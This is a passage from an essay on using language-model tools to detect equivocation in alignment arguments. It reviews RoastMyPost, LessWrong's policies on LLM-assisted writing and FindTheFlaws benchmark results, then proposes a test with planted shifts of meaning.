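A checker could reduce the problem by recording the step it flagged in the argument, rather than the word. After a revision, it would look for the same step in the new draft and check whether the author has supplied the missing premise. Authors who cite a clean report as evidence for their argument should also publish the first report and the number of attempts.

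### Tools and rules on the forums

People already use general-purpose tools of this kind on alignment writing. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute has released RoastMyPost, which uses language models and ordinary code to review blog posts and research documents. According to *Announcing RoastMyPost*, most of its checks are narrow, such as those for facts, spelling, links, mathematics and fallacies. It can import posts directly from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many alignment arguments first appear, and it works best on documents of 200 to about 10,000 words. The announcement doesn't list a check for changes in a term's meaning.

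In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Announcing RoastMyPost*, one user reported that the tool found two real problems in their post. But its fallacy check repeatedly flagged leaps in the introduction as unjustified, although the second half of the post justified them. The user suspected that the tool processes a post in separate chunks, but still planned to use it again.

This is one person's experience with one post, but it points to a problem that would be worse for equivocation. A tool that reads each section of an essay separately can't compare "goal" in the introduction with "goal" in the conclusion. It would miss the shifts that human readers find hardest to catch, and it would flag terms whose definitions are in another section. An equivocation checker needs the whole essay, or at least every definition and every use of the key terms.

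The forums' rules are mostly about using models to write. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) responded to a growing number of posts that looked wholly or partly model-written. It barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text. It allowed established users to use models as writing or research assistants but asked them not to submit unedited or lightly edited output. Asking a model for criticism fits easily within the assistant role.

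*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* describes labelled blocks, added to the site in 2026, that attribute a passage to a particular model. One researcher objected in a comment on the post that the labelling rule, as they read it, would require them to label several of their popular posts as model-written. They had used models substantially for these posts, with light to heavy editing. They worried that readers would take the label to mean "LLM slop", and suggested a tag showing *how much* a model had contributed.

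The comment shows that people are already reading alignment-related research that models helped to write. Readers can't learn much from it, or from a label naming the model, about whether the help made the reasoning better or worse. Knowing which terms a model had introduced or made uniform would be more useful for finding a shift of meaning.

### A test with planted equivocations

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers a good template for testing a checker. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Each contains long solutions or arguments, some sound and some flawed, with notes on the flaws. The researchers scored whether a model could tell sound work from flawed work, and separately whether it could identify the flaw. The table shows the best result by any model they tested.

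| Material | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | Identifying the flaw | Human expert identifying the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to hard science questions | 0.80 | 69% | Not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on the program but bad reasoning | Not measured | 40% | 26% |

Some models' ability to detect a flawed solution did not match their ability to identify the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. A checker with GPT-4o's pattern of results would often correctly flag an essay but point to the wrong word to fix.

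The bottom row is the most relevant to alignment because readers of an alignment argument usually have no wrong answer to alert them to a flaw in the reasoning. Both models and experts did much worse without that clue. The experts' low score is also a reason for caution, since the flaws may have been hard to find or people may have reasonably disagreed about what they were.

To adapt the test to alignment, specialists would write roughly 80 arguments of 1,500 words, each in a sound, an equivocal and a harmlessly ambiguous version, like the arguments about the free program. In the reward example, the sound version would state the added premise and give evidence for it. The equivocal version would replace that paragraph with background material of the same length and rely on a shift in the meaning of "optimises" instead of the premise. All three versions should use the word about equally often,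 so that a model can't tell them apart by counting how often it appears.

About half of the arguments should have conclusions that most specialists accept, and the other half conclusions that most specialists reject. If a checker finds far more equivocations in the arguments with rejected conclusions, it is partly judging the conclusions.

Other specialists would then look for equivocations without knowing how many of the arguments contain a planted shift, and no one would read two versions of the same argument. Their results would show how well people do the task and help catch mistakes in the test. If several of them independently found an equivocation in a supposedly sound version, the researchers should correct that version or leave it out. Recchia and colleagues used a model to decide whether a tested model had identified the right flaw. Here people should do at least some of the grading,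 since a model that makes the same mistake as the checker might accept a wrong explanation.

Small changes to this design would test each of the four failures.

- **Charity:** the checker reads every argument twice, once with instructions to reconstruct it literally and once with instructions to be charitable. If it finds 70% of the planted shifts with the literal instructions and 40% with the charitable ones, charity is hiding them.
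- **Technical terms:** a glossary, as in the test proposed for disputed terms, would show how many of the false alarms come from unfamiliar vocabulary.
- **Shared confusion:** some of the shifts are common in the field's own writing, like the one on "optimises", and others involve terms the specialists invented and defined for the test. A checker that finds the invented shifts but misses the common ones has probably learned the field's habits.
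- **Revision:** authors receive 80 flagged drafts. They revise half of them until the checker passes them, and revise the other half after seeing a single report. Specialists who haven't seen the reports then read all the final drafts.

The revision test needs the most work, and no published study seems to have tried anything like it on equivocation. Suppose the specialists still found the gap in 22 of the 40 drafts that had passed the checker, but in only 12 of the 40 whose authors had seen one report. Passing the checker would then be a bad sign, and authors would do better to read its comments once and not run it again. If the specialists found the gap in only two or three drafts from each group, most authors would have fixed the reasoning and not just the wording, and an editor could reasonably let authors run the checker as often as they liked.
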